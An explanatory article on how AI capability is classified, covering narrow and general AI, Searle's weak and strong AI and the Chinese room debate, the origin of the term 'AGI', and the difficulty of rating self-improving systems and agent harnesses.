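# Classifying AI capability: weak and strong AI, and alternatives for self-improving systems

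## What a classification of AI capability is for

A classification of AI capability is a set of names or levels for what an artificial intelligence system can do. Narrow AI is a system that performs well on one task or a small set of tasks, such as a chess program. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks, though exact definitions differ, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is one far better than people across nearly all of them. The philosopher John Searle coined the older terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" in 1980 for two claims about whether a programmed computer has a mind, and other people later used them loosely for narrow and general ability. Other classifications are scales that rate, for example, how long a task a system can finish or how much it does without supervision. A smaller group of schemes covers systems that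 change their own code or help to build their successors.

Little of this vocabulary has a settled meaning. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), noted that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold, and that the field has no generally accepted test. Musser wrote the same month, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. More test results wouldn't have settled that argument, because the two sides were using the word for different things.

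### Models, agents and benchmarks

Most of these systems are built around a model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or other data and produces an output that depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. Developers run the model on enormous numbers of examples, measure how far each output is from the one they wanted, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. For a large language model, the basic task is predicting the next word of a passage. Musser explains that doing this well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. Further training then rewards the model for correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check them. After that, the weights normally stay the same until the developer trains a new version.

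A model alone turns one input into one output, so engineers put it in a loop to do longer work. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines an agent as a system that observes its situation (files, say, or the result of its last command), chooses an action, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. Under this definition, a model is not an agent when someone calls it once, but becomes one when it runs in a loop with tools and a memory. The harness is everything around the model that makes it an agent: the standing instructions, the tools, the stored notes, and the code that decides when to stop. A harness consists of ordinary text and code that both people and the agent can read and edit, which matters for later sections.

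A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, so that different systems face the same test. ARC-AGI-3, for instance, consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and even the goal by trying things, and people can solve every one of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model. Astra got 62.7% in a standard harness, which lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% in a harness that also preserved its internal reasoning from one request to the next. (The better result was also the cheaper one, at about $19,000 against $26,000.)

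The gap remained in the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that it scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% in the other, the first time any model had reached 100%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat it in the standard harness with 81.2%. Which model is better at ARC-AGI-3 therefore depends on the harness, and a label that names only the model omits a factor that changed GPT-6.2 Astra's score by about thirty points.

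A similar mistake can occur at the level of a company, when one of its systems is credited with work that several did together. Within days of the AGI claims about Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it. The AGI Society rightly warned against crediting the work to a single system.

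### Comparing, forecasting and applying rules

People want labels for at least three purposes, and a label that serves one of them can be useless for another.

Comparison is the least demanding use of a classification, because the scale only has to put systems in the right order. Saying how far ahead one system is also requires each point on the scale to represent the same amount of ability. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) notes that one more degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat, but that nobody has a scale of AI capability with equal steps. Lewis argues that a benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but a small increase in score might reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse.

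A test score can also fail to measure the ability we want to know about. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, from Second Thoughts, gives the example of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which passed the bar exam but lacked the memory and reliable reasoning that practising law requires. The exam was an attractive proxy for that work because it was easy to mark. It was easy to mark because the page contained everything a candidate needed to know about each case, which is rarely true of a client's problem.

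Forecasts need labels that people will still interpret the same way when the forecasts come due. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, published a set of predictions. One gave AI systems roughly a 20% chance of being able, by the end of the year, to write from scratch a paper that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, with proof-checking software to confirm the results, and Cotra concluded that the milestone had been reached. Several people disagreed. They accepted the mathematics but doubted that the agents could explain it well enough to produce the paper unaided. "Write a paper" had meant both finding the result and writing it up, and nobody had needed to separate the two until AI could do the first but perhaps not the second. In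 Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra scored the prediction as ambiguous, though beaten in spirit.

Another prediction, that an AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, caused no such trouble, because several systems got full marks.

A numerical scale can also make forecasts easier to check. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed rating systems by time horizon, the length of task that a system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By early March the best measured figure had already risen from about five hours to about twelve, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) Cotra conceded that the forecast looked much too low. The meaning of "24 hours" was clear,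 but the measurement was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the twelve-hour estimate.

The definition of "general AI" can change a forecast by years. The forecasting site Metaculus has shown an estimate of September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first "general" one. The two questions have different criteria, so two people could each quote a Metaculus forecast for general AI and give dates about three years apart.

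Rules are the hardest case, because whoever stands to lose when a rule takes effect has a strong reason to contest the label. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft used to contain terms that depended on the arrival of AGI. According to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, fixed dates have replaced that trigger. When a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was now formally declaring AGI, he replied that the word no longer had any bearing on the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a mission-level, even spiritual, concept. Both parties can easily agree on whether a date has passed, but a date doesn't measure what the systems can do. A government that wants to require reports or human review once AI reaches some level of capability can't use a date instead without defeating the purpose of the rule, so it needs a level that an outsider can check.

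Loose wording also lets a system meet a criterion in a way nobody intended. Suppose a rule had taken effect when a computer first wrote a published book. According to Second Thoughts, that happened in 1984, when a simple special-purpose program named Racter produced a volume of stories and aphorisms.

### Five questions behind the labels

Much of the confusion comes from using one word for several questions. The introductory site AISafety.info has a glossary of about a dozen terms for the point at which AI becomes "truly intelligent", and they are plainly not rival answers to a single question. At least five are worth keeping apart:

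- Does the system have a mind?
- How well does it perform?
- How many kinds of task can it do?
- How much does it do unaided?
- How does it change?

Searle's strong AI is the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. No benchmark score settles whether a computer has one, and a person who thinks Astra is superb at mathematics can hold any view on the question. People still bring it into arguments about capability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people now use the term AGI to mean either superintelligence or something like being conscious or having a soul.

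A system's performance can be high while its generality is low, or the reverse. Musser points out that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate but general. A single scale from "weak" to "strong" has no sensible place for either, because ranking the calculator higher ignores breadth and ranking the language model higher ignores accuracy.

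Autonomy, or how much a system does unaided, is also a separate matter. A thermostat can run unattended for years, but what it does is not impressive. In contrast, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explains that this means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The research intern therefore performs at a high level, but its autonomy is firmly limited. That limit is partly a choice, so the same system could have more autonomy at another company, or at the same company a month later.

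The familiar labels cover the question about change least, and the later parts of this subject depend on it. Many systems change only when their developer trains a new version. Others rewrite their own harness, produce their own training data, or help design the next model. People worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which a system's improvements also make it better at producing further ones. A system might do this without being general, so anyone watching only for AGI could miss it. AISafety.info defines a seed AI as one with enough programming ability to start such a process, and adds that it might not qualify as AGI at first.

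### Rating a moment and rating a process

Performance, generality and autonomy can be assessed at a particular time. An evaluator tests one version of the model in one harness, and the result holds for that version. A rating of change, however, has to cover a period of time and may not describe any single system.

Suppose two agents get the same score on a benchmark today. One stays the same until its developer replaces it, while the other edits its own harness every night and keeps the edits that seem to help. A rating of current capability would be the same for both, and that may be all that someone choosing between them this afternoon needs. But a safety officer who tested both last month also needs to know which one modifies itself, because that agent has changed since the test and its results may no longer apply.

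METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example of rating a process. It estimates how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its main finding is that progress is roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work is probably responsible for most of the increase. This speedup is a property of the whole company, including its people and computers, over many months, not of any model.

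Such ratings are more informative than a score but much less reliable. Outsiders can't repeat this one, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing scale that Lewis complains of hardly matters for ranking two models, but it matters very much here because "twice the rate" compares the progress made in two different periods. If a point in 2026 represents more or less progress than a point in 2024, the ratio is off by an unknown amount, and a confidence range doesn't by itself account for that.

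Classifications built for self-improving systems have this problem too. Chen and colleagues sort methods in a grid, by what the system improves and by who checks the improvement. A system that improved its answers, then its evaluator (whatever decides that one version is better than another), then its way of doing research would appear in three separate cells, and nothing would show that these were stages in the development of one system. Chen and colleagues considered recording the trajectory too, but left it as an open problem because they knew of no measurement in their set of 1,250 papers that could capture it.

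At the end of 2026, AI agents are capable but very uneven. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). METR found rapid gains on tasks that a computer can mark, but when it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

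## Searle's weak and strong AI

Searle (1980) introduced the two terms in *Minds, brains, and programs* while asking what computer simulations of human thinking can teach us about the mind. He defined weak AI as the view that "the principal value of the computer in the study of the mind" is as "a very powerful tool", for example for stating and testing hypotheses more precisely. Strong AI is the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", meaning that it "can be literally said to understand and have other cognitive states". Strong AI, as he defined it, also holds that if the programmed computer has cognitive states, its program explains how people think. He did not object to weak AI, at least in that article.

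Searle's example of strong AI was the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, which wrote programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. People who are asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, although the story doesn't tell them. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had a "script", a stored description of what normally happens in restaurants. Searle chose the program because he knew it best, and thought that the same arguments would apply to any computer simulation of human thinking.

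Searle added in a note that Schank might not hold the strong view. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon certainly seemed to hold it, since they wrote that the cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as in human beings. Searle said he liked how straightforward their claim was.

### The Chinese room

Searle tested a theory of the mind by imagining that his own mind worked as the theory describes. He knew no Chinese. He imagined being locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, then receiving a second batch and some rules in English for matching its symbols with those in the first. A third batch comes with more rules, for choosing which symbols to hand back. He can recognise the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions. They call the rules a program and refer to the symbols he hands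 back as answers.

With good enough rules and enough practice, his Chinese answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. They find both sets of answers equally good, but he understands only the English.

In handling the Chinese, the man is doing what a computer does, so Searle concluded that Schank's computer understood nothing of its stories either. He was more cautious about whether programs explain human thinking. He thought the room shows that running the program isn't enough for understanding. He allowed that symbol manipulation might still play a part when people understand English, but said nobody had given a reason to think it does.

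### Three premises

Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, later set out the argument as three axioms:

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax alone neither amounts to semantics nor guarantees it.

It follows that running a program neither amounts to having a mind nor guarantees one, so strong AI is false.

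"Formal" in the first premise means that the rules identify symbols by shape, regardless of what they stand for. A typical rule might be to print a 0, move one square to the left and erase a 1. A computer can be made from any material that can carry the symbols, and Searle cites a design that uses a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. He therefore thought that a program has no physical powers of its own beyond producing its next step. The philosopher Margaret Boden objected that a running program makes a machine do things, which gives the program "a toehold in semantics". Searle would attribute those effects to the machine, because the same program on different hardware might not have them.

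The second premise is that thoughts are about things, a property philosophers call intentionality. Thinking about the last election involves attaching meanings to words, which Searle could not do with Chinese symbols. A few critics say that even human thoughts have no such content, and that brains also only manipulate symbols. That would make people and computers alike in this respect, but it would also mean that nobody understands anything in Searle's sense.

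Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Searle took it to be a logical truth, and defended it by imagining that the man in the room treats the symbols as chess moves, while someone looking through the window might interpret them as stock market predictions. Nothing in the symbols makes one of these readings correct.

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland replied with a thought experiment in which someone waves a magnet in a dark room. No visible light appears, even though light is an electromagnetic wave. They suggested that expecting to recognise understanding by looking at symbol manipulation might be just as mistaken as expecting to see light in that room. Searle answered that physicists can explain light by the causal powers of electromagnetic radiation, but formal symbols have no physical powers to discover.

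Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig object to the premise in *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of the 2003 edition of their AI textbook. They argue that it denies functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of what it is made of. In their view, the Chinese room persuades only people who already doubted that programs could understand. One could equally look at brain cells blindly following the laws of biochemistry and ask where the mind is. This criticism of the appeal to intuition seems right, but it leaves the chess example unanswered. Something has to make a symbol mean hamburger and not bishop, and the two best-known replies to Searle are attempts to supply it.

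### The systems reply

One reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, is that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. On this view, the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't, and asking whether he understands is like asking whether a computer's processor alone can take cube roots.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head, without the room, perhaps outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which symbol means hamburger. Searle added that if having inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand things too, since someone could describe digestion as information processing.

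The trouble with this answer is that a man who contains a system need not be the system. David Cole gives a version of this objection in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Chinese Room Argument*. Suppose the people outside ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't give Searle's height or say what he ate, and his memories and opinions won't influence them. If running the program creates someone who understands Chinese, that person isn't Searle, so his failure to understand Chinese isn't evidence that nobody does. The philosopher Ned Block likewise compared the case to two people sharing one head.

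Searle had considered a milder form of this, in which the man has separate subsystems for English and Chinese. He replied that the Chinese subsystem would know only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He argued that the only reason to suppose it understood more was that its answers were good, and he and his critics disagreed about whether good answers are enough to show understanding.

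Searle was right that good answers don't prove the room contains a second mind. But he needed to show that it doesn't contain one, because he had offered the room as a case of the right program running without understanding. He described strong AI as the claim that any computer with the right program must be thinking, so one clear counterexample would refute it. A room that might contain a second mind isn't a clear counterexample, so it isn't the "simple and decisive refutation" he claimed in 1990.

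### The robot reply

People at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera to see and arms to act. Such a robot could connect the word for hamburger with actual hamburgers, which Schank's program never encountered.

Searle first replied that if the robot needs causal connections with the world in order to understand, then running the program isn't enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this, so the camera only gives him more symbols to match.

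Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who had helped develop the computational theory of mind, accepted that the program alone is not enough but thought Searle was wrong about the robot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor argued that a man shuffling paper in the robot's head is the wrong kind of causal link between a symbol and a hamburger, and that its failure doesn't show that every kind would fail. He admitted that nobody knew which kind was right.

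At the time, many philosophers were coming to think that words get their meaning partly from their connections with the world. On that view, the man inside can't settle what the robot's symbols mean by introspection. Searle never accepted this and continued to tie meaning to consciousness. The robot reply is therefore a serious defence of the idea that computers could understand, but not of strong AI as Searle defined it.

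### Ability is a separate question

Neither definition mentions how well a computer performs. Schank's program could handle a few questions about restaurants, yet some people held that it literally understood them. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, wrote in 1979 that even thermostats "can be said to have beliefs". Searle thought this was absurd, because a theory of mind should distinguish minds from thermostats. But if McCarthy was right, a device that can only turn the heating on and off has a rudimentary mind.

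A dim program could thus vindicate strong AI if it had a mind because of its programming, while a program that outperformed everyone at everything could still be weak AI in Searle's sense, a powerful tool and nothing more. (Strictly speaking, the two terms name views about computers and not types of computer.)

Searle applied this to Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov, when he reviewed a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books in 1999. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second and rated them using about 8,000 factors. Searle called it a wonderful achievement by its engineers, but denied that it was thinking about chess, because it had no way of knowing that its symbols stood for chess pieces. He then granted, for the sake of argument, all of Kurzweil's predictions about what computers would be able to do,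 but said these successes were irrelevant to whether computers are conscious.

Searle's later use of the distinction to dismiss a danger is harder to defend. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes Searle's review of a book on superintelligence by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The review says that superintelligent computers would not rise up and kill us, because they have "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Hibbard answers that the danger lies in how a machine behaves, whether or not it is conscious. This is surely correct, because a machine can do a great deal of harm without malice, even if real malice may require a mind. Searle himself agreed that a computer can drive a car without being conscious, and it can also crash one without being conscious.

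### Programs that rewrite themselves

Self-modification does not by itself affect Searle's argument. Suppose the man in the room has an eraser, and the book includes rules such as "if you receive these symbols, cross out rule 212 and write the following in its place". He can follow these rules by shape, just like the others. After a year, all the original rules for answering questions might be gone and the answers might be far better, but he would still know no Chinese, because at every step he would have been carrying out a formal procedure. The whole year could be described as one fixed program that treats most of the rule book as data it may edit. Better answers don't affect the argument either, because Searle assumed from the start that the answers were perfect.

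The same applies if a system uses its rules to improve how it makes improvements. Recursive self-improvement could greatly affect what the system can do, but it would give Searle no new reason to think the system had a mind.

Searle also applied his argument to neural networks, which run on weights instead of a list of written rules. Modern AI models are networks of this kind. In the 1990 article he replaced the room with a gym full of English speakers, each doing the job of one node in a network. None of them understands Chinese, and a single man could do all their calculations one after another, since any computation that runs in parallel can also run in sequence. The man could also do the extra arithmetic needed to train the network. The Churchlands agreed with Searle about programs like Schank's but thought that brain-like networks were different, and that a whole network might understand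 what no single node does. Searle accepted that a large enough gym might have mental features, just as a brain does, but said that they would not come from the computation.

Searle's argument does not cover self-change that involves new hardware. He regarded brains as machines, so he never denied that machines could think. He also allowed that an artificial device with the brain's causal powers could think, perhaps using a quite different chemistry. If an AI system designed hardware with those powers for its successor, the successor might have a mind. Searle would attribute this to the successor's physical properties rather than to the program it was running.

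The best argument against Searle combines learning and causal contact with the world. Searle said that the man in the room could never understand Chinese because he had no way to learn what the symbols meant, but he had no way to learn because he was locked in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Tim Crane argued that if Searle memorised the rules and then began "acting in the world of Chinese people", he would probably soon work out what the symbols meant.

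A robot could change its own weights when it makes mistakes. If it fetches a sandwich when someone asks for a hamburger, it is corrected and adjusts until it reliably fetches hamburgers. Its internal symbol for hamburgers then depends on hamburgers in a way that the symbols in a prewritten rule book did not. Searle held that any meaning in a computer exists only in the minds of its programmers and users, but perhaps no programmer ever assigned this symbol a meaning. The chess interpretation also looks much weaker. An onlooker could still read the robot's symbols as chess moves, but that wouldn't explain why the robot keeps fetching hamburgers.

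Searle could reply that corrections and camera images reach the program only as more symbols. He could also say that Crane's man learns because he already has a mind, with which he can see a hamburger and connect it with a word. The example leaves open whether a program that adjusts numbers is doing the same thing. These are reasonable answers, but they rely less on the Chinese room than on Searle's belief that meaning requires consciousness, and someone who doesn't share that belief has little reason to accept them.

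Even if the learning argument succeeds, it does not show that self-modification creates understanding, because it relies mainly on the robot's contact with the world. It gives no reason to think that a program in a sealed computer would gain understanding by repeatedly rewriting itself to match symbols better. The robot would presumably keep whatever understanding it had if its engineers froze its weights. Crane himself concluded that thinking can't simply be symbol manipulation, which is the part of Searle's position that matters for strong AI.

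### The textbook hypotheses

Students of AI often learn different definitions of these terms. *Philosophical Foundations* defines the weak AI hypothesis as the claim that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and the strong AI hypothesis as the claim that machines that do so are actually thinking, not just simulating thought.

The weak hypothesis is a bigger claim than Searle's weak AI. Hardly anyone disputes that computers are useful for studying the mind, but people did dispute whether machines could act intelligently. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that formal rules could never capture human expertise. Russell and Norvig's chapter listed open-ended conversation among the tasks that computers did badly at the time. By 2022, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, language models could write college-level essays and pass graduate school admission exams. This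 progress is direct evidence for the weak hypothesis. The hypothesis's focus on behaviour also brings the term "weak AI" closer to its later use for narrow ability.

The strong hypothesis claims less than the view Searle attacked. It requires a machine to think, but not purely because of its program. An artificial brain made of the right materials could satisfy it, and Searle would not have objected to that. The hypothesis also omits a claim that Searle included in his definition of strong AI, that the program explains human thought. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes two claims that could each be true without the other: strong AI, which says that some artificial computation is thought, and computationalism, which says that all thought is computation.

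Russell and Norvig argue for the strong hypothesis with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a patient's neurons one at a time with electronic devices that have the same inputs and outputs. The patient's behaviour stays the same, so someone with a fully electronic brain will still say "Ouch" when poked with a stick. Searle thought that conscious experience would gradually disappear while the patient kept talking as before. But whatever produces the "Ouch" in the electronic brain is also present in an ordinary one, so if Searle were right, consciousness would seem to have no effect on what any of us say, which is hard to believe. Patricia Churchland pointed out, however, that the argument may prove too much. The same reasoning would apply if the surgeons replaced the whole brain at once with an enormous table listing a response to every input, and few people think that a table could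 be conscious.

Russell and Norvig say that most AI researchers take the weak hypothesis for granted and don't care about the strong one, as long as their programs work. They compare asking whether machines think to asking whether they fly or swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and this makes no difference to the engineers. Searle would object that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet, so simulating something is different from doing it. But a computer simulation of addition is addition. Whether thinking is more like a storm or addition depends on which theory of mind is correct, and building a more capable computer doesn't tell us which one is.

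## How weak and strong came to mean narrow and general

By the early 2000s, some people who worked on AI or wrote about its future were using "strong AI" for a machine with broad abilities, whether or not it had a mind. It isn't clear who did this first. The best known of them was Ray Kurzweil, whose book Searle had reviewed in 1999. Kurzweil paired "strong" with "narrow" instead of Searle's "weak".

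Kurzweil was describing AI in terms of breadth by 1991, when he told an interviewer that researchers were creating systems that could "emulate human intelligence within a narrow domain" (recounted in TechRadar's *What will people do in the year 2050*). *Advanced Human Intelligence* (Treder, 2005) quotes two definitions from Kurzweil's August 2005 Forbes essay, and neither mentions consciousness. Narrow AI equals or exceeds human intelligence "for specific tasks", such as routing phone calls or landing aeroplanes, and strong AI is "machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence".

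Strong AI now had two opposites, Searle's "weak" and Kurzweil's "narrow", and readers could easily take them for synonyms. This is probably partly why "weak AI" came to mean narrow AI. "Weak" was an unfortunate word for Kurzweil's narrow systems, because they did their one job at least as well as a person.

A month after the essay, Kurzweil (2005) defined strong AI differently in *The Singularity Is Near*, as "artificial intelligence that exceeds human intelligence". He may have thought the two definitions equivalent, because he argued that any machine at human level would necessarily go far beyond it. Machines can copy what they have learned to one another, remember exactly, and combine peak skills that no single person has time to master. But his own timetable makes the equivalence doubtful. He expected strong AI in about 2029, along with a machine that could pass for a person in conversation,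 which he compared to an average educated human. He wrote that a hundred such people picked from a shopping mall wouldn't get very far if asked to improve human intelligence, and he put the enormous expansion of intelligence in the mid-2040s.

In a talk from the 2020s, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil* on the site LifeArchitect.ai, Kurzweil kept his earlier predicted date of 2029 but used a new term, "artificial general intelligence".

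### The origin of "AGI"

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which argued that advanced AI, or factories that could copy themselves, might set off an arms race too fast for anyone to stabilise. Gubrud used "advanced AGI" to mean systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need human intelligence.

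Gubrud defined AGI in terms of replacing people because he thought they limited military production. People get tired, make mistakes and resist "being herded into senseless wars". A machine could remove that limit without having a mind, and he wrote that it need not be "conscious". His definition doesn't require the machine to understand anything, unlike Searle's definition of strong AI, which left out how well a machine performs.

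The term went largely unnoticed until other people came up with it again. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to broad, powerful AI, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this too provocative because "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense", as he said in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel felt that it lacked pizazz but couldn't find anything better. He dates the suggestion to "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, puts it in 2001.

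Goertzel and Pennachin saw two problems with Kurzweil's term "strong AI". The first was that if the new systems were strong, the existing ones were presumably weak, which seemed needlessly insulting to their creators and was odd in the case of Deep Blue, "a rather strong chess player". Kurzweil avoided the insult by using "narrow" as the opposite, but they thought "narrow" and "strong" were poorly matched. The second was that Searle had already given "strong AI" another meaning. Goertzel's summary of that meaning differs slightly from the original. He describes Searle's hypothesis as the view that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume that it does, whereas Searle's strong AI was the claim that running the right program is enough to produce a mind.

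Goertzel and Pennachin's book defined AGI in terms of "self-understanding and autonomous self-control", together with the ability to solve varied problems and to learn to solve new ones that the system didn't know about when it was created. This definition set no human standard and didn't mention replacing workers. A system that could run a mine and plan a battle without understanding itself could qualify under Gubrud's definition but not under the book's. A reflective machine that learned many kinds of things, but none as well as an adult, would qualify under the book's definition but not under Gubrud's. AGI therefore had two quite different meanings almost from the start.

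The term AGI has since acquired more meanings. Burnell and colleagues observe that people often use it as shorthand for various kinds of highly capable system, and METR cites a December 2024 TechCrunch report that Microsoft and OpenAI had a financial definition. New Savanna's *A note on AGI as concept and as* (2022) calls it "an aspirational term, not a technical one", which never named a particular technology or mechanism. That description seems fair, since someone chose the phrase by email as a book title.

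### Four meanings of "strong AI"

The term that Goertzel avoided stayed in use, and people now use it for at least four things:

- **General ability.** The system can do a wide range of tasks. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines AGI along these lines, as skill across at least the range of intellectual tasks that a human can do.
- **Human-level ability.** The system does those tasks about as well as a person.
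- **Superintelligence.** The system does them far better, as in Kurzweil's book.
- **Consciousness.** The system has experiences, or a mind. This is the closest to Searle's meaning.

A system can be strong in one of these senses without being strong in the others. The earliest large language models, for instance, were strong only in the first sense. A machine with the mind of a mouse would be strong only in the sense of being conscious.

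Reference works often conflate the four. An encyclopedia entry in A Medley of Potpourri's *Artificial general intelligence* (2026) begins its section on terminology with "AGI is also known as strong AI, full AI, human-level AI", but it does add that some academic sources reserve "strong AI" for programs that are sentient or conscious. IBM's *What is strong AI?* equates strong AI with AGI, then adds that such a machine would be as intelligent and self-aware as a person and could solve problems of any kind. In Shortform's *What’s “strong AI”?*, a summary of Kurzweil's ideas, strong AI will exceed every aspect of human intelligence, "including the attainment of conscious thought".

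IBM's account shows the harm in mixing these meanings. IBM says weak AI might answer questions or play chess, but not both. Strong AI can do a variety of things, and over time "develops a human-like consciousness instead of simulating it, like weak AI". Any current chatbot can answer questions and play some chess, so by this account it isn't weak. A trusting reader would conclude that it is becoming conscious, only because it can do two things. Conversely, someone who is sure that computers have no minds may call them all weak AI, and then expect each to be good at only one task.

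The cognitive scientist Antonio Lieto objects to this conflation in his 2021 book *Cognitive Design for Artificial Minds*. He argues that current work in AI and cognitive modelling fits the weak AI hypothesis, which should not be confused with narrow AI. His concern is with researchers who model programs on human memory or reasoning. People tend to assume that these researchers must believe in strong AI, but a model can help explain a mental process without being one. Such a program could also be broad enough to count as general AI while still being weak AI.

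Lieto is plainly right about Searle's terms. People can still use "weak" to mean narrow, and doing so is an error only if they switch between the two meanings in the middle of an argument.

### Why "human-level" misleads

Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, argued that the term "human-level AI" is misleading, although it seems safer because it doesn't mention minds. The skills of an AI system develop at different rates. If they develop independently, the system will have the full set of human skills only when the slowest one catches up, and by then many of the others will be far beyond human level. For example, if the last skill is noticing that a colleague is upset, computers will by then have been superhuman at arithmetic for most of a century and at chess for decades. The first machine with every human skill would therefore be what we'd usually think of as extremely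 superhuman, rather than the equal competitor that "human-level" suggests.

Part of the gap may come from tools rather than intelligence, since a person with a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic too. But Gubrud had already pointed out in 1997 that a reasoning computer would have "immediate, direct access" to number-crunching processors and databases. It would also work without rest, and its owners could copy it without twenty years of schooling. Gubrud concluded that merely to reproduce human intelligence is "probably to surpass human capability". This is close to Kurzweil's argument, but it would hold even if all the machine's skills reached human level on the same day.

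AGI and superintelligence are still distinct under Grace's argument, however. A machine that is superhuman at arithmetic but only adequate at dealing with upset colleagues is not far better than people at nearly everything, as a superintelligence would be. How much it could do would depend on how often its weaker skills limited its stronger ones.

The argument also implies that human-level AI may come too late to serve as a warning sign, because its date depends on the machine's worst skill, while much of the impact may come from its best ones. The uneven systems that settled open problems in mathematics in 2026 aren't human-level in Grace's sense, but we can infer very little from that about what they can do.

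A second problem Grace raised is that "human-level AI" can mean either a machine that matches human thinking at any price or one that does so for what a human would charge. The expensive version could plausibly arrive years earlier and matter much less to the economy, since few employers would replace a clerk with a machine that costs a thousand times as much. People often imagine the two arriving together because both have the same name.

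The term "human-level" also leaves open which human is meant. Kurzweil asked whether human-level composing means composing like Beethoven or like the average person. The answer could easily make a difference of years in when AI counts as human-level.

### Attempts at repair

The label in Grace's title, "at-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI", addresses both of the problems she raised, but it doesn't help with the Beethoven example. It is also very awkward to say in conversation. Grace let readers decide whether anyone should adopt new terms.

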